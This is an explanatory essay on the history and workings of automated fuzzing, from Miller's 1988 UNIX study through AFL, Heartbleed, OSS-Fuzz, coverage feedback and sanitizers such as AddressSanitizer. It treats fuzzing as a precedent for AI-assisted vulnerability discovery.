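# Automated fuzzing as a precedent for AI vulnerability discovery

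## What fuzzing is and how it grew

Fuzzing is a way of testing software in which a tool, the fuzzer, runs a program on a very large number of automatically generated inputs and monitors it for failures. Most of the inputs are junk, or valid files with a few bytes changed, and a well-written program rejects them with an error message. A program with a bug may instead crash, hang or read memory it shouldn't. The fuzzer then saves the input that caused the failure so that a developer can reproduce and fix it. The method goes back to a university class in 1988. Since 2016, Google has run it continuously on widely used open-source software.

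### An out-of-bounds read

A bug is a mistake that makes a program behave wrongly. It is also a vulnerability if an attacker can use it to break a security property, for instance to read other people's data or take over a machine. An exploit is the input or code that does this, and a zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to those who could fix it. Fuzzers have mostly hunted memory-safety bugs, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not. The programming language C makes these easy to commit, because C does not check whether an index falls inside an array:

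```c
char word[10] = "hello";

void echo(int n)              /* n comes from the input */
{
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
        putchar(word[i]);     /* nothing checks that n is at most 10 */
}
```

The array `word` holds ten bytes. If `n` is 5, the function prints "hello". If `n` is 20, the loop reads past the end of the array and also prints the next ten bytes in memory. If those bytes belong to a password and the output goes to a stranger over the network, the bug is a vulnerability. Adding one line that rejects any `n` above 10 fixes it.

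An over-read like this usually causes no crash. The program prints too much and carries on, so a tester who only watches for crashes will miss the bug. Catching it requires a better verifier, meaning an automatic procedure that decides whether a candidate result counts as a success (here, whether an input exposes a bug). The simplest verifier checks whether the program crashed. A sanitizer is stricter. It uses checks that the compiler builds into the program to stop it as soon as it breaks a rule, such as by reading outside a buffer. In the example, it would halt the loop at `word[10]`. Neither verifier helps much with a logic bug, in which the program does the wrong thing without a memory error, such as accepting a forged signature.

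### Line noise

A researcher at the University of Wisconsin was logged in from home over a telephone line during a thunderstorm. Rain made the line noisy, and the stray characters crashed ordinary programs. Barton Miller turned this observation into a class project in 1988, which led to the first fuzzer. *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (Miller, Fredriksen and So, 1989) reported the results, and a computing journal published it in 1990.

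Miller and colleagues' tool produced streams of random characters, from 1,000 to 100,000 bytes long, some with only printable characters and some with unprintable ones too. A second tool sent these characters through a simulated terminal to interactive programs such as text editors. Scripts ran 88 standard utilities on seven versions of UNIX, though they ran only one utility on one of the versions. After each run, the script checked for a "core" file, the memory dump that UNIX leaves when a program crashes. The tests looked only for crashes and hangs, not for incorrect output.

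On each of the other six systems, between 24 and 33 percent of the utilities crashed or hung. The utilities that failed included vi and emacs, the two most popular screen editors. Even on IBM's AIX, a commercially tested product with the lowest failure rate, 12 of 49 utilities failed, which suggests that ordinary product testing was missing this kind of error.

The researchers traced the failures by hand, reading source code, and found unchecked arrays and bad pointers among the most common causes. In one utility, a formatter for C programs, a loop kept storing characters in an array without checking its length. This was the same mistake as in `echo`, except that the formatter wrote past the end of the array instead of reading past it. Two other programs failed because they used an input routine with no length limit, the same one the Internet worm had exploited shortly before to get into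 machines. The study was about reliability, but its implications for security were already apparent. The researchers acknowledged the method's limits, saying they could not even estimate how many bugs remained.

Five years later the group repeated the exercise in *Fuzz Revisited* (1995) and found that a "distressingly large number" of utilities still crashed. Although fuzzing had made the bugs in the earlier study easy to find, about 40 percent of them were still there in exactly the same form, according to *Fuzzing* (2012), a survey by McNally, Yiu and colleagues for the Australian defense department.

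The 1995 study also exposed a weakness of purely random input. One new tool sat between graphical applications and the display server and tampered with their messages. Random messages revealed no flaws, while combinations of garbled and valid messages made about 58 percent of the applications crash or hang. Programs reject obviously invalid input early, before the deeper code runs. McNally and colleagues give the extreme example of a program that first verifies a 32-bit checksum, which a random input passes about once in four billion tries.

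### Files and protocols

Testers later got around this in two ways. They could describe the format to the fuzzer, as a project at the University of Oulu in Finland did for network protocols from 1999, or they could start from a valid file and damage it slightly. Files drew particular attention after September 2004, when a flaw in Microsoft's code for JPEG pictures showed that opening an image could be dangerous.

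At the Black Hat security conference, Sutton and Greene (2005) presented *The Art of File Format Fuzzing*, which describes a routine for finding vulnerabilities. The tester chooses a file type and an application that opens it, creates altered files, opens each one automatically, monitors for errors, and then works out which errors are exploitable. Blind alteration required no knowledge of the format but broke checksums and gave many false positives. Format-aware fuzzing kept the checksums valid but was only as complete as the written description of the format, and a thorough description took a long time to write. Their tools found vulnerabilities in Microsoft products and RealPlayer, among others, and they predicted that the rate of discovery would rise. A textbook chapter, O'Reilly's *File Format Fuzzing*, records an "impressive number" of file-parsing vulnerabilities for 2005 and 2006.

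McNally and colleagues write in their survey that attackers took up fuzzing around the turn of the century and software makers' own testing teams followed. That order is suggestive, but the survey's category of attackers is loose. Its account of "black-hat" tools cites Sutton and Greene, who worked for a security company and presented their findings in public.

### AFL and Heartbleed

American fuzzy lop (AFL), which Michal Zalewski of Google's security team wrote in 2013, made fuzzing easy. It is a coverage-guided fuzzer, which means it keeps and mutates the inputs that made the program execute new code. Zalewski had written a more elaborate fuzzer in 2007 but abandoned it because it did little better than cruder brute-force tools. It was also brittle, and every other target program needed a tweak or two. In *Historical Notes*, part of the documentation of AFL's successor, AFL++, he argues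 that a technique that makes finding a bug ten times more likely but runs a hundred times slower is a bad tradeoff. He also limited AFL to three settings, arguing that a tool with many mostly gives its users ways to get them wrong.

The Heartbleed bug became public on April 7, 2014. It was in OpenSSL, a library that many websites use to encrypt their traffic. OpenSSL handles "heartbeat" messages, in which one computer sends some data and the other returns it. Its code used the length stated in the message without checking it against the data that had arrived, so a false length made the server send back up to 64 kilobytes of neighboring memory. This was the same kind of mistake as in the `echo` example, on a larger scale, and the repair took only a few lines. The bug had been in released versions since March 2012. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues,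 2025) cites a figure of about 2.0 million exposed web servers. A breach that began with Heartbleed compromised the data of an estimated 4.5 million hospital patients.

According to Wheeler's *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed* (2014), fuzzers had missed Heartbleed mainly because most of them watched for crashes, which over-reads seldom cause. Two teams found the bug independently that spring, within two weeks of each other. Neel Mehta's team at Google found it by reading the source code. Engineers at the Finnish company Codenomicon found it with a fuzzer, after giving it a description of the protocol and adding an extension that checked whether the server's replies met certain expectations.

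Exactly a year after the disclosure, the journalist and security researcher Hanno Böck reported in *How Heartbleed could've been found* (2015) that general-purpose tools could find the bug too. AFL could only feed files to a program, and the bug was in network code, so Böck wrote a harness, a small program that passes generated inputs to the code under test. The harness ran the opening exchange of an encrypted connection between two copies of OpenSSL in memory, and it could replace any one message with the contents of a file. Böck compiled a vulnerable version of OpenSSL with AFL's instrumentation and with AddressSanitizer, which first appeared in 2012, and used AFL to fuzz the first message of the exchange. After about six hours, AFL found an input that made AddressSanitizer halt the program, and the error report pointed to the heartbeat function.

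AddressSanitizer's speed helped make this practical, because a fuzzer runs the same program millions of times. According to Böck, AddressSanitizer slows a program by a factor of about 1.8, while Valgrind, an older memory checker, slows it by a factor of about 20.

The experiment had an obvious weakness because Böck knew the bug was there, though he says he tried not to use that knowledge. Zalewski was skeptical even though his own tool had found the bug. In a mailing-list message, *Re: Hanno Boeck found Heartbleed using afl + ASan!* (2015), he warned that people looking for a known bug almost inevitably tune their setup toward it, and asked whether anyone would have run the tool this way before the bug was known. Wheeler replied the same day that wrapping network code so that a file fuzzer can reach it is a general technique, unlike the narrow rules that makers of code-scanning tools were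 adding to catch Heartbleed after the fact.

Wheeler has the stronger argument about the method. Nothing in the harness was specific to heartbeats, and a newcomer would probably also start with the first message. But Zalewski's question still applies to 2014. AFL was barely known then, and Böck recalls that he couldn't get an early version to work with AddressSanitizer. The components existed before the disclosure, but nobody had combined them and used them to test OpenSSL.

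### The loop

Google's *Announcing OSS-Fuzz* (December 1, 2016) introduced a free service for continuously fuzzing important open-source projects. Google had developed it with the Core Infrastructure Initiative, which had also funded OpenSSL after Heartbleed. The service was already running about four trillion test cases a week and had found 150 bugs.

The announcement describes one of them from start to finish. FreeType, a library that draws text on more than a billion devices, received a change to its source code. Within hours the fuzzer hit an input that made FreeType read two bytes outside a buffer, and AddressSanitizer stopped the program. OSS-Fuzz notified the maintainer, he fixed the bug, and OSS-Fuzz confirmed the fix, all within a day. The same four steps make up any fuzzing campaign:

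| Step | What the machine does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Generate | Makes new inputs, often by altering a saved set, the corpus | Supply starting inputs or a description of the format |
| Run | Executes the code on each input | Write the harness and the build instructions |
| Check | Looks for a crash, a hang or a sanitizer error | Decide in advance which rules to enforce |
| Report | Saves the failing input and, in OSS-Fuzz, notifies developers and tests the fix | Judge how serious the bug is and repair it |

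Fuzzing still needs people at the start, to write harnesses, and at the end, to report crashes. In 2023 Google described writing harnesses as one of the few parts of the process that nobody had yet automated, and as a lot to expect of maintainers who are often volunteers. In a 2026 podcast interview, Security Cryptography Whatever's *Facing the Vulnpocalypse with lcamtuf*, Zalewski named both tasks as bottlenecks and said that maintainers want a crash they can repeat, reported in the way they prefer to work. His guess as an insider is that automated tools account for 80 or 90 percent of the bugs that people find and fix in web browsers.

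Fuzzing runs without anyone checking the outputs, which is unusual in testing. An ordinary test needs someone to work out the correct output for each input, a difficulty testers call the oracle problem. Fuzzing avoids it, as Wheeler explains, by checking only whether something bad happened. Four trillion runs a week would be infeasible otherwise. But this means a wrong output passes unless it triggers a crash or a sanitizer error, so a clean run proves very little.

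This arrangement also makes fuzzing a useful precedent for AI. A language model can read code and flag a vulnerability, but someone then has to check whether it is real. For memory-safety bugs, the means of checking already existed. Miller's scripts looked for core files in the late 1980s, and AddressSanitizer was catching over-reads in 2012. Google did not report its first trials of language models in OSS-Fuzz, where they wrote harnesses, until 2023. The intervening years show the effects of finding bugs with little effort and checking them automatically, without language models.

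Three questions about that record affect what to expect now. Who gained from fuzzing, given that attackers and defenders could download the same fuzzers? What did years of continuous fuzzing miss, and was the search or the verifier the cause? How much of the record applies to agents, which are language models that read code, run tools and act over many steps toward a goal? Agents can use the same crash checks as a fuzzer, but they can also report bugs that no crash check would confirm.

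## How coverage feedback steers the search

Checking for crashes detects a bug once an input triggers it but doesn't help find that input, because nearly every run ends without a crash and the check gives the same result for all of those runs. Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022), in *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, ran ten fuzzers on 24 programs, testing each pairing 20 times for 23 hours each. They chose program versions known to contain unusually many bugs. On seven of the programs, no fuzzer found a bug in 4,600 hours of computing per program, so a search guided only by crashes would have had no feedback on them.

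Coverage-guided fuzzers also measure which parts of the program each input reaches, and this changes far more often than an input exposes a bug. Even if a picture file that passes the header check exposes no bug, small changes to it are more likely to reach deeper code than small changes to a file that failed at the first byte. AFL turned this idea into a short loop, and many later fuzzers copied it.

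### AFL's loop

```
corpus = the starting inputs
seen   = the edges and counts those inputs produce

repeat until someone stops the fuzzer:
    parent = choose an input from corpus
    repeat many times:
        child = a mutated copy of parent
        clear the map, then run the program on child
        if the program crashed or hung:
            save child for a developer
        else if the map shows anything not in seen:
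            add child to corpus
            add its edges and counts to seen
```

AFL favors small, fast inputs when choosing a parent. For each piece of code reached so far, it finds the saved input that is smallest and fastest to run, then assembles a small set of these that together reach all of that code. According to AFL++'s *Technical Details*, the white paper that Zalewski wrote for the original AFL, this set is usually five to ten times smaller than the whole corpus. AFL skips the other inputs between 75 and 99 percent of the time. Still, in *Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing as Markov Chain*, Böhme, Pham and Roychoudhury (2017) observed that most tests exercise the same few paths through a program. They explored more paths with the same number of tests by favoring inputs that take rare ones.

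AFL starts mutating a new input methodically, flipping its bits one after another, adding and subtracting small numbers, and writing in values that often cause trouble, such as 0 and the largest integer. It then moves to a stage called havoc, which makes several random changes at once and can lengthen or shorten the file. Later it splices two saved inputs together. These steps need no knowledge of the file format.

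AFL prioritizes speed when it runs the program on each input. It abandons any run that takes more than about five times as long as normal. It also loads the program once and copies the waiting process for each input, which makes fast programs run 1.5 to 2 times as quickly.

### The edge map

A compiler divides a program into basic blocks, which are stretches of instructions that always run from beginning to end. An edge is a jump from one block to another. When AFL compiles a program, it gives every block a random number and inserts a few instructions that update a map of 65,536 one-byte counters:

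```
index      = current XOR (previous >> 1)
map[index] = map[index] + 1
```

Here `current` is the number of the block that is starting, and `previous` is the number of the block that ran before it. XOR compares two numbers bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ, and `>> 1` shifts a number one bit to the right, which halves it and drops any remainder. Suppose block A is number 12 and block B is number 10. A jump from A to B increases counter 12, because 10 XOR 6 is 12. A jump from B to A increases counter 9, because 12 XOR 5 is 9. Without the shift, both jumps would increase counter 6, and AFL could not tell them apart.

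Two unrelated edges sometimes share a counter by chance, so AFL can miss new code. According to the white paper, about 7 percent of edges collide in a program with 10,000 branches, and 30 percent in one with 50,000. Zalewski accepted the collisions because a small map fits in the processor's fast memory and takes only microseconds to check. *BullsEye* (2026), a paper on fuzzing device firmware, still describes a 64-kilobyte map of this kind.

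AFL also tracks roughly how often each edge ran, sorting the counts into eight buckets: 1, 2, 3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31, 32–127, and 128 or more. A loop that goes from 47 rounds to 48 stays in the same bucket, so AFL ignores the change. In the `echo` function from the previous section, the loop runs `n` times. Once AFL has an input with `n` equal to 5, it would keep one with `n` equal to 8, although both inputs run the same code. That brings the search closer to 11, where the loop reads past the end of the array.

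AFL decides whether to keep an input by checking individual edges and their counts, not the whole path. Suppose one run passes through blocks A, B, C, D and E, and another through A, B, C, A and E. AFL keeps the second input because the jumps from C to A and from A to E are new. If a later run circles through A, B and C three times before going on to D and E, it follows a new path but has no new edges, so AFL keeps that input only because some edges now fall in a higher count bucket. Comparing whole paths would make almost every input look new, and the corpus would grow out of control. With AFL's rule, the corpus typically levels off at 1,000 to 10,000 inputs.

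Zalewski tested how much each part of the signal contributes by fuzzing GNU patch, a utility that applies a list of changes (a "diff") to a file. The only starting input was a dummy text file, which reached 163 edges.

| What guided the search | Edges reached | Best input generated |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 265 | The first four bytes of a diff |
| New blocks | 1,130 | An almost valid diff |
| New edges | 2,070 | A valid diff with one chunk of changes |
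| New edges and bucketed counts | 2,597 | A diff with four chunks |

The unguided search ran for a comparable number of cycles. The tool's developer ran the test on just one program, but the rows differ only in the feedback used. With the full signal, AFL progressed from plain text to a multi-part diff without any description of the format.

### Guessing four bytes

Many file formats begin with a fixed "magic" value, and the program rejects any file without it. The two checks below both look for the text `bad!` at the start of the input:

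```c
/* Version 1: one byte at a time */
if (s[0] == 'b')
    if (s[1] == 'a')
        if (s[2] == 'd')
            if (s[3] == '!')
                abort();

/* Version 2: all four bytes as one 32-bit number */
if (read32(s) == 0x21646162)
    abort();
```

A blind fuzzer has the same chance of success with either. Four bytes can take 256 × 256 × 256 × 256 values, so random guessing needs about 4.3 billion tries on average, or about 50 days at 1,000 runs a second.

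Coverage feedback greatly reduces the number of tries needed for version 1, because the fuzzer can find the bytes one at a time. Starting from `xxxx`, it needs about 256 guesses at the first byte to reach `bxxx`. That input reaches a new branch, so the fuzzer saves it and mutates it further. Another 256 or so guesses at the second byte give `baxx`, and so on. The total is 4 × 256, or about 1,000 tries, which takes a second.

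That figure assumes that the fuzzer always works on the right byte. A slide presentation of the Markov chain paper gives 4,096 tries for the same program, because the fuzzer picks one of the four positions at random each time and so needs four times as many tries for each step. In a 100-byte file, the same reasoning gives about 100,000 tries, which still take less than two minutes. The search is this short because coverage feedback rewards each correct byte, so the fuzzer can make a series of small guesses instead of one guess among billions.

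Version 2 gives AFL no feedback for partial matches. The processor compares all four bytes in one instruction, and the program takes the same branch whether none or three are right. The map for `badx` is identical to the map for `xxxx`, so AFL discards `badx` and is back to guessing among 4.3 billion values. The fuzzer may therefore take a second or weeks to pass the check, depending on how the programmer or compiler expressed it.

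### Splitting and logging comparisons

One remedy is to turn version 2 back into version 1. *Circumventing Fuzzing Roadblocks with Compiler Transformations* (2016), announced on AFL's mailing list, describes laf-intel, a compiler extension that does this automatically. It splits 16-, 32- and 64-bit comparisons into chains of one-byte comparisons, so each correct byte opens a new branch again. It does the same for text comparisons if one of the two texts is known at compile time. The method needs the program's source code, and the fuzzer still has to guess every byte.

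The other remedy is to read the expected value from the running program. To check for a magic value, the program has to hold both the expected value and the one it received. *REDQUEEN* (Aschermann, Schumilo and colleagues, 2019) presents a fuzzer that records both. In its example, a program requires the eight bytes `MAGICHDR`, which would take about 18 billion billion tries to guess blindly. The fuzzer runs the program once on the input `TestSeedInput` and logs a comparison between `TestSeed` and `MAGICHDR`. It then replaces `TestSeed` with `MAGICHDR` in the input and runs the program again. It also tries values one higher and one lower, in case the program was testing for "less than" or "greater than".

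The logged value may occur in several places in the input, or match part of it only by coincidence. To make any match more likely to be the right one, REDQUEEN first overwrites as much of the input with random bytes as it can without changing the coverage. A wrong guess does little harm, because the next run simply produces no new coverage. Logging slows the program down, but the fuzzer does it only once for each new input it saves and performs the millions of ordinary runs at full speed.

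Checksums are harder because the correct value changes with the rest of the file. REDQUEEN temporarily disables a check that looks like a checksum, fuzzes the code behind it, and uses the logged values to repair the checksum in any interesting input. If the repair fails, it restores the check. On a standard set of GNU tools, REDQUEEN reached the same coverage 2 to 200 times as fast as laf-intel and another improved version of AFL. It also found 65 new bugs in real software, ten of them in Linux file system drivers.

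AFL++ adopted both remedies. Its version of comparison logging, CmpLog, stores the values from the last 256 times each comparison ran. Fioraldi, Maier and colleagues (2020), in *AFL++*, also made the fuzzer try less often to solve comparisons it has failed on before. In their tests of these and other additions, each technique improved results on some programs and worsened them on others. CmpLog also depends on the input value reaching the comparison nearly unchanged. If the program scrambles the value first, the fuzzer cannot find the logged value in the file.

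### Changing the input or the signal

Other fuzzers keep AFL's loop and change how the program runs, what an input consists of, or what counts as new.

AFL normally launches a complete program and gives it a file. LibFuzzer, which Google developed, becomes part of the program under test and repeatedly calls one function inside a single process, which avoids creating a new process for each input. However, someone has to write a harness for that function, and a run must not leave behind data that affects the next one. Böhme and Falk (2020) note in *On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery* that libFuzzer stops at the first crash by default. LibFuzzer also measures progress more broadly than AFL, combining edges and their counts with other signals, such as the values in comparisons and which function called which.

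Syzkaller, a fuzzer for operating system kernels, generates sequences of system calls as input. Programs use system calls to request services from the kernel, such as opening a file or reading from it. A single random call rarely gets far, since a read only makes sense after an earlier call has opened something to read. Syzkaller works from written descriptions of the arguments each call takes and the results later calls can use, and it mutates a sequence by adding, removing or altering calls. The kernel records which of its code each sequence reached, and syzkaller keeps the sequences that reached new code.

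Google was preparing for an automated bug-finding contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The practice problem came with a harness for one part of Linux, so syzkaller, which targets the whole kernel, was a poor fit. Google's engineers connected AFL to the harness instead, copying the kernel's coverage record into AFL's map after every run. The connection worked, but hours of fuzzing did not easily find the vulnerability unless the starting inputs were already close to one that triggered it. The engineers blamed the complicated input format and slow runs. Coverage feedback can only build on partial successes, which were too rare in this case.

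Fuzzilli faces a similar difficulty with JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. Changing random characters in a JavaScript program mostly produces code that the browser rejects as a syntax error. Fuzzilli's main target, the browser's just-in-time compiler, is even harder to reach because it translates code into fast machine code only after the code has run many times. The compiler also assumes that the code will keep handling the same types of data. Groß, Koch and colleagues (2023) explain in *FUZZILLI* that a test has to run the same code repeatedly in a predictable way and then break the pattern. Earlier fuzzers wrapped every statement in error handling to keep faulty programs running, but the compiler treats such code differently, so these fuzzers missed many of its bugs.

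Fuzzilli avoids the syntax problem by mutating programs in a simpler language of its own, FuzzIL, and translating them into JavaScript just before running them. A mutation might change an operation, or insert part of another program and connect it to existing variables. The translation guarantees that the syntax is correct and that variables exist before the program uses them. A program can still fail while it runs, for instance by calling something that isn't a function. Fuzzilli's design document sets a target of more than 50 percent valid programs. Fuzzilli then uses branch coverage to choose which programs to keep, as AFL does.

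Other variants change which coverage information the fuzzer records. *Same Coverage, Less Bloat* (2022) surveyed 27 coverage-guided fuzzers and found that most record edges, not just blocks. But edges do not show the order in which larger pieces of code ran. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* describes a program that passes data through a series of plugins, each of which changes shared variables. Running the plugins in a different order can leave the program in a different state without changing the edge map. Context-sensitive coverage addresses this by combining each edge with the chain of function calls that led to it. A related method, n-gram coverage, combines the current block with several blocks before it. Both methods fill the map faster, which causes more collisions, and Fioraldi and colleagues also found that context-sensitive coverage slows the fuzzer.

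Value coverage steers the fuzzer toward new data instead of new code. GitHub's example is a web server function that divides by 4,312 minus a number supplied by the client. The function had run 1,910 times without a crash because none of those runs supplied 4,312, which would cause a division by zero. CmpLog would not help, since the code contains no comparison to log. A tester can instead divide the range of the number into buckets and have the fuzzer treat each bucket as a separate branch. Doing this for every variable would add too many inputs to the corpus, so someone has to pick the variables that matter, which GitHub's researcher says takes experience.

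### How well coverage tracks bugs

A fuzzer can't find a bug in code that it never runs, but running the code is not enough to trigger the bug. Böhme and colleagues analyzed 17 programs and found an average rank correlation of 0.91 between branches covered and bugs found, where 1 would mean that the two always rise together. The correlation for individual programs ranged from 0.61 to above 0.99. Part of the correlation arises because both totals can only go up during a campaign.

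The researchers then tested whether the fuzzer that covers the most code also finds the most bugs, and found a much weaker link. The ten fuzzers' rankings by coverage and by bugs found agreed only moderately (0.50 on the same scale). Even when two fuzzers differed clearly on both measures, the one with more coverage was usually not the one that found more bugs on 10 to 20 percent of the programs.

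A follow-up suggests that coverage was not the main problem. In *In Bugs We Trust?*, Madadi, Lee and colleagues (2026) suspected that the bug counts were unreliable because bugs are so scarce. They divided the same benchmark programs into random halves and ranked the fuzzers by bugs found on each half. The agreement between the two rankings was only 0.37. Coverage on one half predicted the bug ranking on the other half better, at 0.63. This advantage disappeared on Magma, a benchmark with 138 known bugs, where the figures were 0.60 and 0.61. So when bugs are scarce, coverage can be a better guide to a fuzzer's ability than the number of bugs it finds.

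Coverage is a worse guide to when to stop fuzzing. The fuzzers reached most of their 23-hour total of branches in the first 15 minutes. Böhme and colleagues also cite an earlier study of random testing in which more than half of the bugs appeared late in the campaign, while branch coverage rose only from 90 to 94 percent. New inputs can expose bugs in code that the fuzzer has already run many times.

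These benchmarks mostly compare coverage-guided fuzzers with each other, so they don't measure how much the feedback contributes. Vikram and Padhye (2026) came closer to measuring this in *Fuzzing with Agents?*. They had a language-model agent read the source code of seven Java libraries and write a generator of valid inputs for each. Adding coverage feedback and mutation to these generators typically raised branch coverage by less than 3 percent, which was not statistically significant. With human-written generators, the feedback made a significant difference every time. The agent's generators already encoded much of what a fuzzer would otherwise have to find by trial and error. The study measured coverage, not bugs, but it suggests that feedback is most valuable when nobody has worked out in advance what the program will accept.

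## How a crash becomes a reliable bug report

Coverage feedback can lead a fuzzer to an input that triggers a bug, but the fuzzer reports that input only if the run visibly fails. Over-reads seldom cause a failure because, as *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) notes, an out-of-bounds read crashes a program only if it touches unmapped memory, meaning addresses the operating system has not given the program. A sanitizer stops the program even if the read would not have crashed it. A fuzzing service then has to turn the stopped run into a report that a developer can act on.

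### A one-byte overread

Suppose the `echo` function from the first section receives an `n` of 11, so the loop reads `word[10]`, one byte too far. In an ordinary build, the program prints one extra character and exits normally. If AFL already has an input with `n` equal to 8, it discards the new one, because 8 and 11 rounds of the loop fall in the same bucket.

A program compiled with AddressSanitizer stops when it tries to access a byte it may not use. The tool records which bytes are usable in a table called shadow memory. In *AddressSanitizer*, Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues start from the fact that memory allocators usually begin each block at an address divisible by 8. The usable bytes in any aligned group of eight therefore come first, so a single shadow byte can record how many there are. A value of 0 means that all eight are usable, a value from 1 to 7 means that only that many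 are, counting from the first, and a negative value means that none are.

The compiler inserts a check before each memory access. For an access of one, two or four bytes, it works like this:

```
k = shadow[address >> 3]
if k != 0 and (address & 7) + size > k:
    report the error and stop
```

Here `address >> 3` divides the address by 8 to find the right shadow byte, and `address & 7` is the remainder. Suppose `word` starts at address 800. Its ten bytes fill one group of eight and the first two bytes of the next, so the shadow bytes are 0 and 2. Reading `word[9]`, at address 809, gives a remainder of 1. Adding the access size of 1 byte gives 2, which is not more than the shadow byte's value of 2, so the read goes ahead. Reading `word[10]` gives 2 + 1 = 3, which is more than 2, so the program stops.

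This wouldn't work if another object began right after the array. An array of exactly 16 bytes fills two groups, so a one-byte overread would land in the next object, where the shadow byte permits access. AddressSanitizer therefore surrounds every object with redzones, strips of memory it marks as unusable. In the original version, redzones were at least 32 bytes long, and 128 bytes by default for memory that a program requests while running.

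When a program has finished with a block of memory, it returns the block to the allocator, but a bug may leave an old pointer to it in use. The allocator soon gives the same block to other code, and the old pointer then leads to memory that looks valid. To catch such errors, AddressSanitizer marks freed blocks as unusable and holds them in a quarantine, originally of 256 megabytes, before the allocator can reuse them. In its first ten months, the tool found more than 300 previously unknown bugs in the Chromium browser, including 210 uses of freed memory and 73 overflows of memory requested at run time.

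AddressSanitizer's checks slowed a standard set of C and C++ programs by 73 percent on average and more than tripled their memory use. LLVM's current documentation, *AddressSanitizer*, gives a typical slowdown of 2 times. Checking only writes cut the slowdown to 26 percent in the original tests, but it would have missed over-reads such as Heartbleed.

Some memory errors still get past the checks. An access far outside an array can jump over the redzone and land in another valid object. A program may also use a freed block after it has left quarantine. To save time, the original version checked only the ends of a large block copy, so a copy that ended inside another object could pass. Code compiled without the checks, such as a system library, mostly goes unchecked.

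### Other sanitizers

MemorySanitizer detects when a program uses memory it never set. That memory holds whatever earlier code left there, so the program may behave differently from run to run or leak old data. According to LLVM's *MemorySanitizer*, the tool typically slows a program down by a factor of three. It is also awkward to set up. Mozilla warns Firefox developers that it easily gives false alarms unless they instrument every library, because it cannot detect when an uninstrumented library sets a value.

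UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer looks for operations whose result the C language leaves undefined, such as dividing by zero or shifting a number by too many bits. It can also flag arithmetic that is legal but often unintended, such as an unsigned number wrapping around to zero when it gets too large. Developers can therefore disagree about whether some of its reports are bugs, whereas a use of freed memory is clearly a bug.

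ThreadSanitizer detects data races, in which two threads of a program access the same memory at the same time, at least one of them writes to it, and nothing controls the order. LLVM's *ThreadSanitizer* documentation lists a slowdown of 5 to 15 times and a memory overhead of 5 to 10 times. With a tenfold slowdown, a fuzzer tests only a tenth as many inputs in the same time on the same machine.

### What a sanitizer error establishes

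An AddressSanitizer error is very strong evidence that the program broke a memory rule on that run. Serebryany and colleagues say that the tool produces no false positives, and LLVM's documentation advises developers who suspect one to look again. The documentation lists one exception, an optional check on C++ containers that can report false errors when only part of a program is instrumented.

Developers also want to know whether the fault lies in the library or in the harness that called it, and whether an attacker could exploit it, but they can't determine either from the sanitizer's output.

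*FuzzAgent* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from libaom, a video-encoding library. A language model had written a harness that passed the encoder an image made of one brightness plane and two color planes. The fuzzer could choose between two image formats, the first with color planes a quarter of the size of the brightness plane and the second with all three planes the same size. The harness always allocated the smaller color planes, so when the fuzzer chose the second format, the encoder read past the end of the buffer, and AddressSanitizer correctly reported an overflow.

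The harness was at fault, but the report looked like a library bug because the read happened inside the encoder, six library functions below the harness. PromeFuzz, an earlier tool that uses a language model to judge crashes from the call trace and a summary of the library's documentation, attributed the crash to libaom. The library could not check how much memory the harness had allocated, because in C a function often has to rely on its caller to get this right. The rule that the harness broke was in the description of the image formats, not of the function that crashed.

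Mistakes like this can far outnumber the real bugs. In tests on 20 C and C++ libraries, Lyu and colleagues found that only 0.32 percent of PromeFuzz's reports were library bugs. Their own tool inspects the values in memory at the time of the crash, and 102 of its 128 candidates were library bugs. They were testing a competitor, so the comparison may favor their tool, but the libraries' maintainers acknowledged or fixed 90 of the 102. *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework* (2026) describes contacting the maintainers of 50 OSS-Fuzz projects about AI-generated harnesses. The maintainers' main concern was trust, because earlier automated tools had sent them many reports whose sanitizer traces looked legitimate but came from defective harnesses.

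This limits a claim by Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, a report from the AI company Anthropic. They write that tools like AddressSanitizer "perfectly separate real bugs from hallucinations", and all 112 bugs they sent to Firefox were real. But Firefox is a favorable case because a browser has to withstand any web page, so if a page causes a memory error, the browser is at fault. A library function can reasonably require its caller to follow certain rules, so when a call causes a memory error, someone has to check whether the caller followed them.

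Exploitability depends on what an attacker can control after the error. Carlini and colleagues describe a memory error in the video library FFmpeg that writes a few bytes outside a buffer, but they judged that it would be difficult to turn into a working exploit. Exploits were also much rarer than crashes in their benchmark on open-source projects, where Anthropic's model produced 595 crashes in the two mildest of five severity classes but took full control of a program's execution on only ten targets.

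Fuzzing services estimate how dangerous a bug is from the type of crash it causes. A null dereference, in which the program follows a pointer that leads nowhere, usually just stops the program, while an out-of-bounds write may let an attacker take it over. *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (Ding and Le Goues, 2021) sorted 23,907 bugs this way. About 52 percent were of types that mainly make software unavailable, such as timeouts, and 14 percent were of types that mainly could leak data. Only 2 percent were buffer overflow writes, which are a kind of out-of-bounds write.

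A run without an error establishes even less, because it tests only the code and values it used, and only against the rules the sanitizer checks. One bug can also hide others, because AddressSanitizer stops the program at the first error. According to LLVM's documentation, it does this because memory may already be corrupt and later reports could be misleading. But if nearly every input hits the same bug, the fuzzer rarely reaches the code that would run after it. Google's system had checked 16,211 bugs for this problem, and Ding and Le Goues found that 11 percent of them were "fuzz blockers."

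### Reproducing and shrinking the input

ClusterFuzz, the Google system that runs OSS-Fuzz's fuzzers, does most of the work of turning a crash into a bug report. Ding and Le Goues reproduce one such report, issue 20000, which describes an integer overflow in binutils, a set of tools for working with compiled programs. The report includes an input that triggers the error, the names of the harness and the sanitizer, and a two-day window in which the error first appeared.

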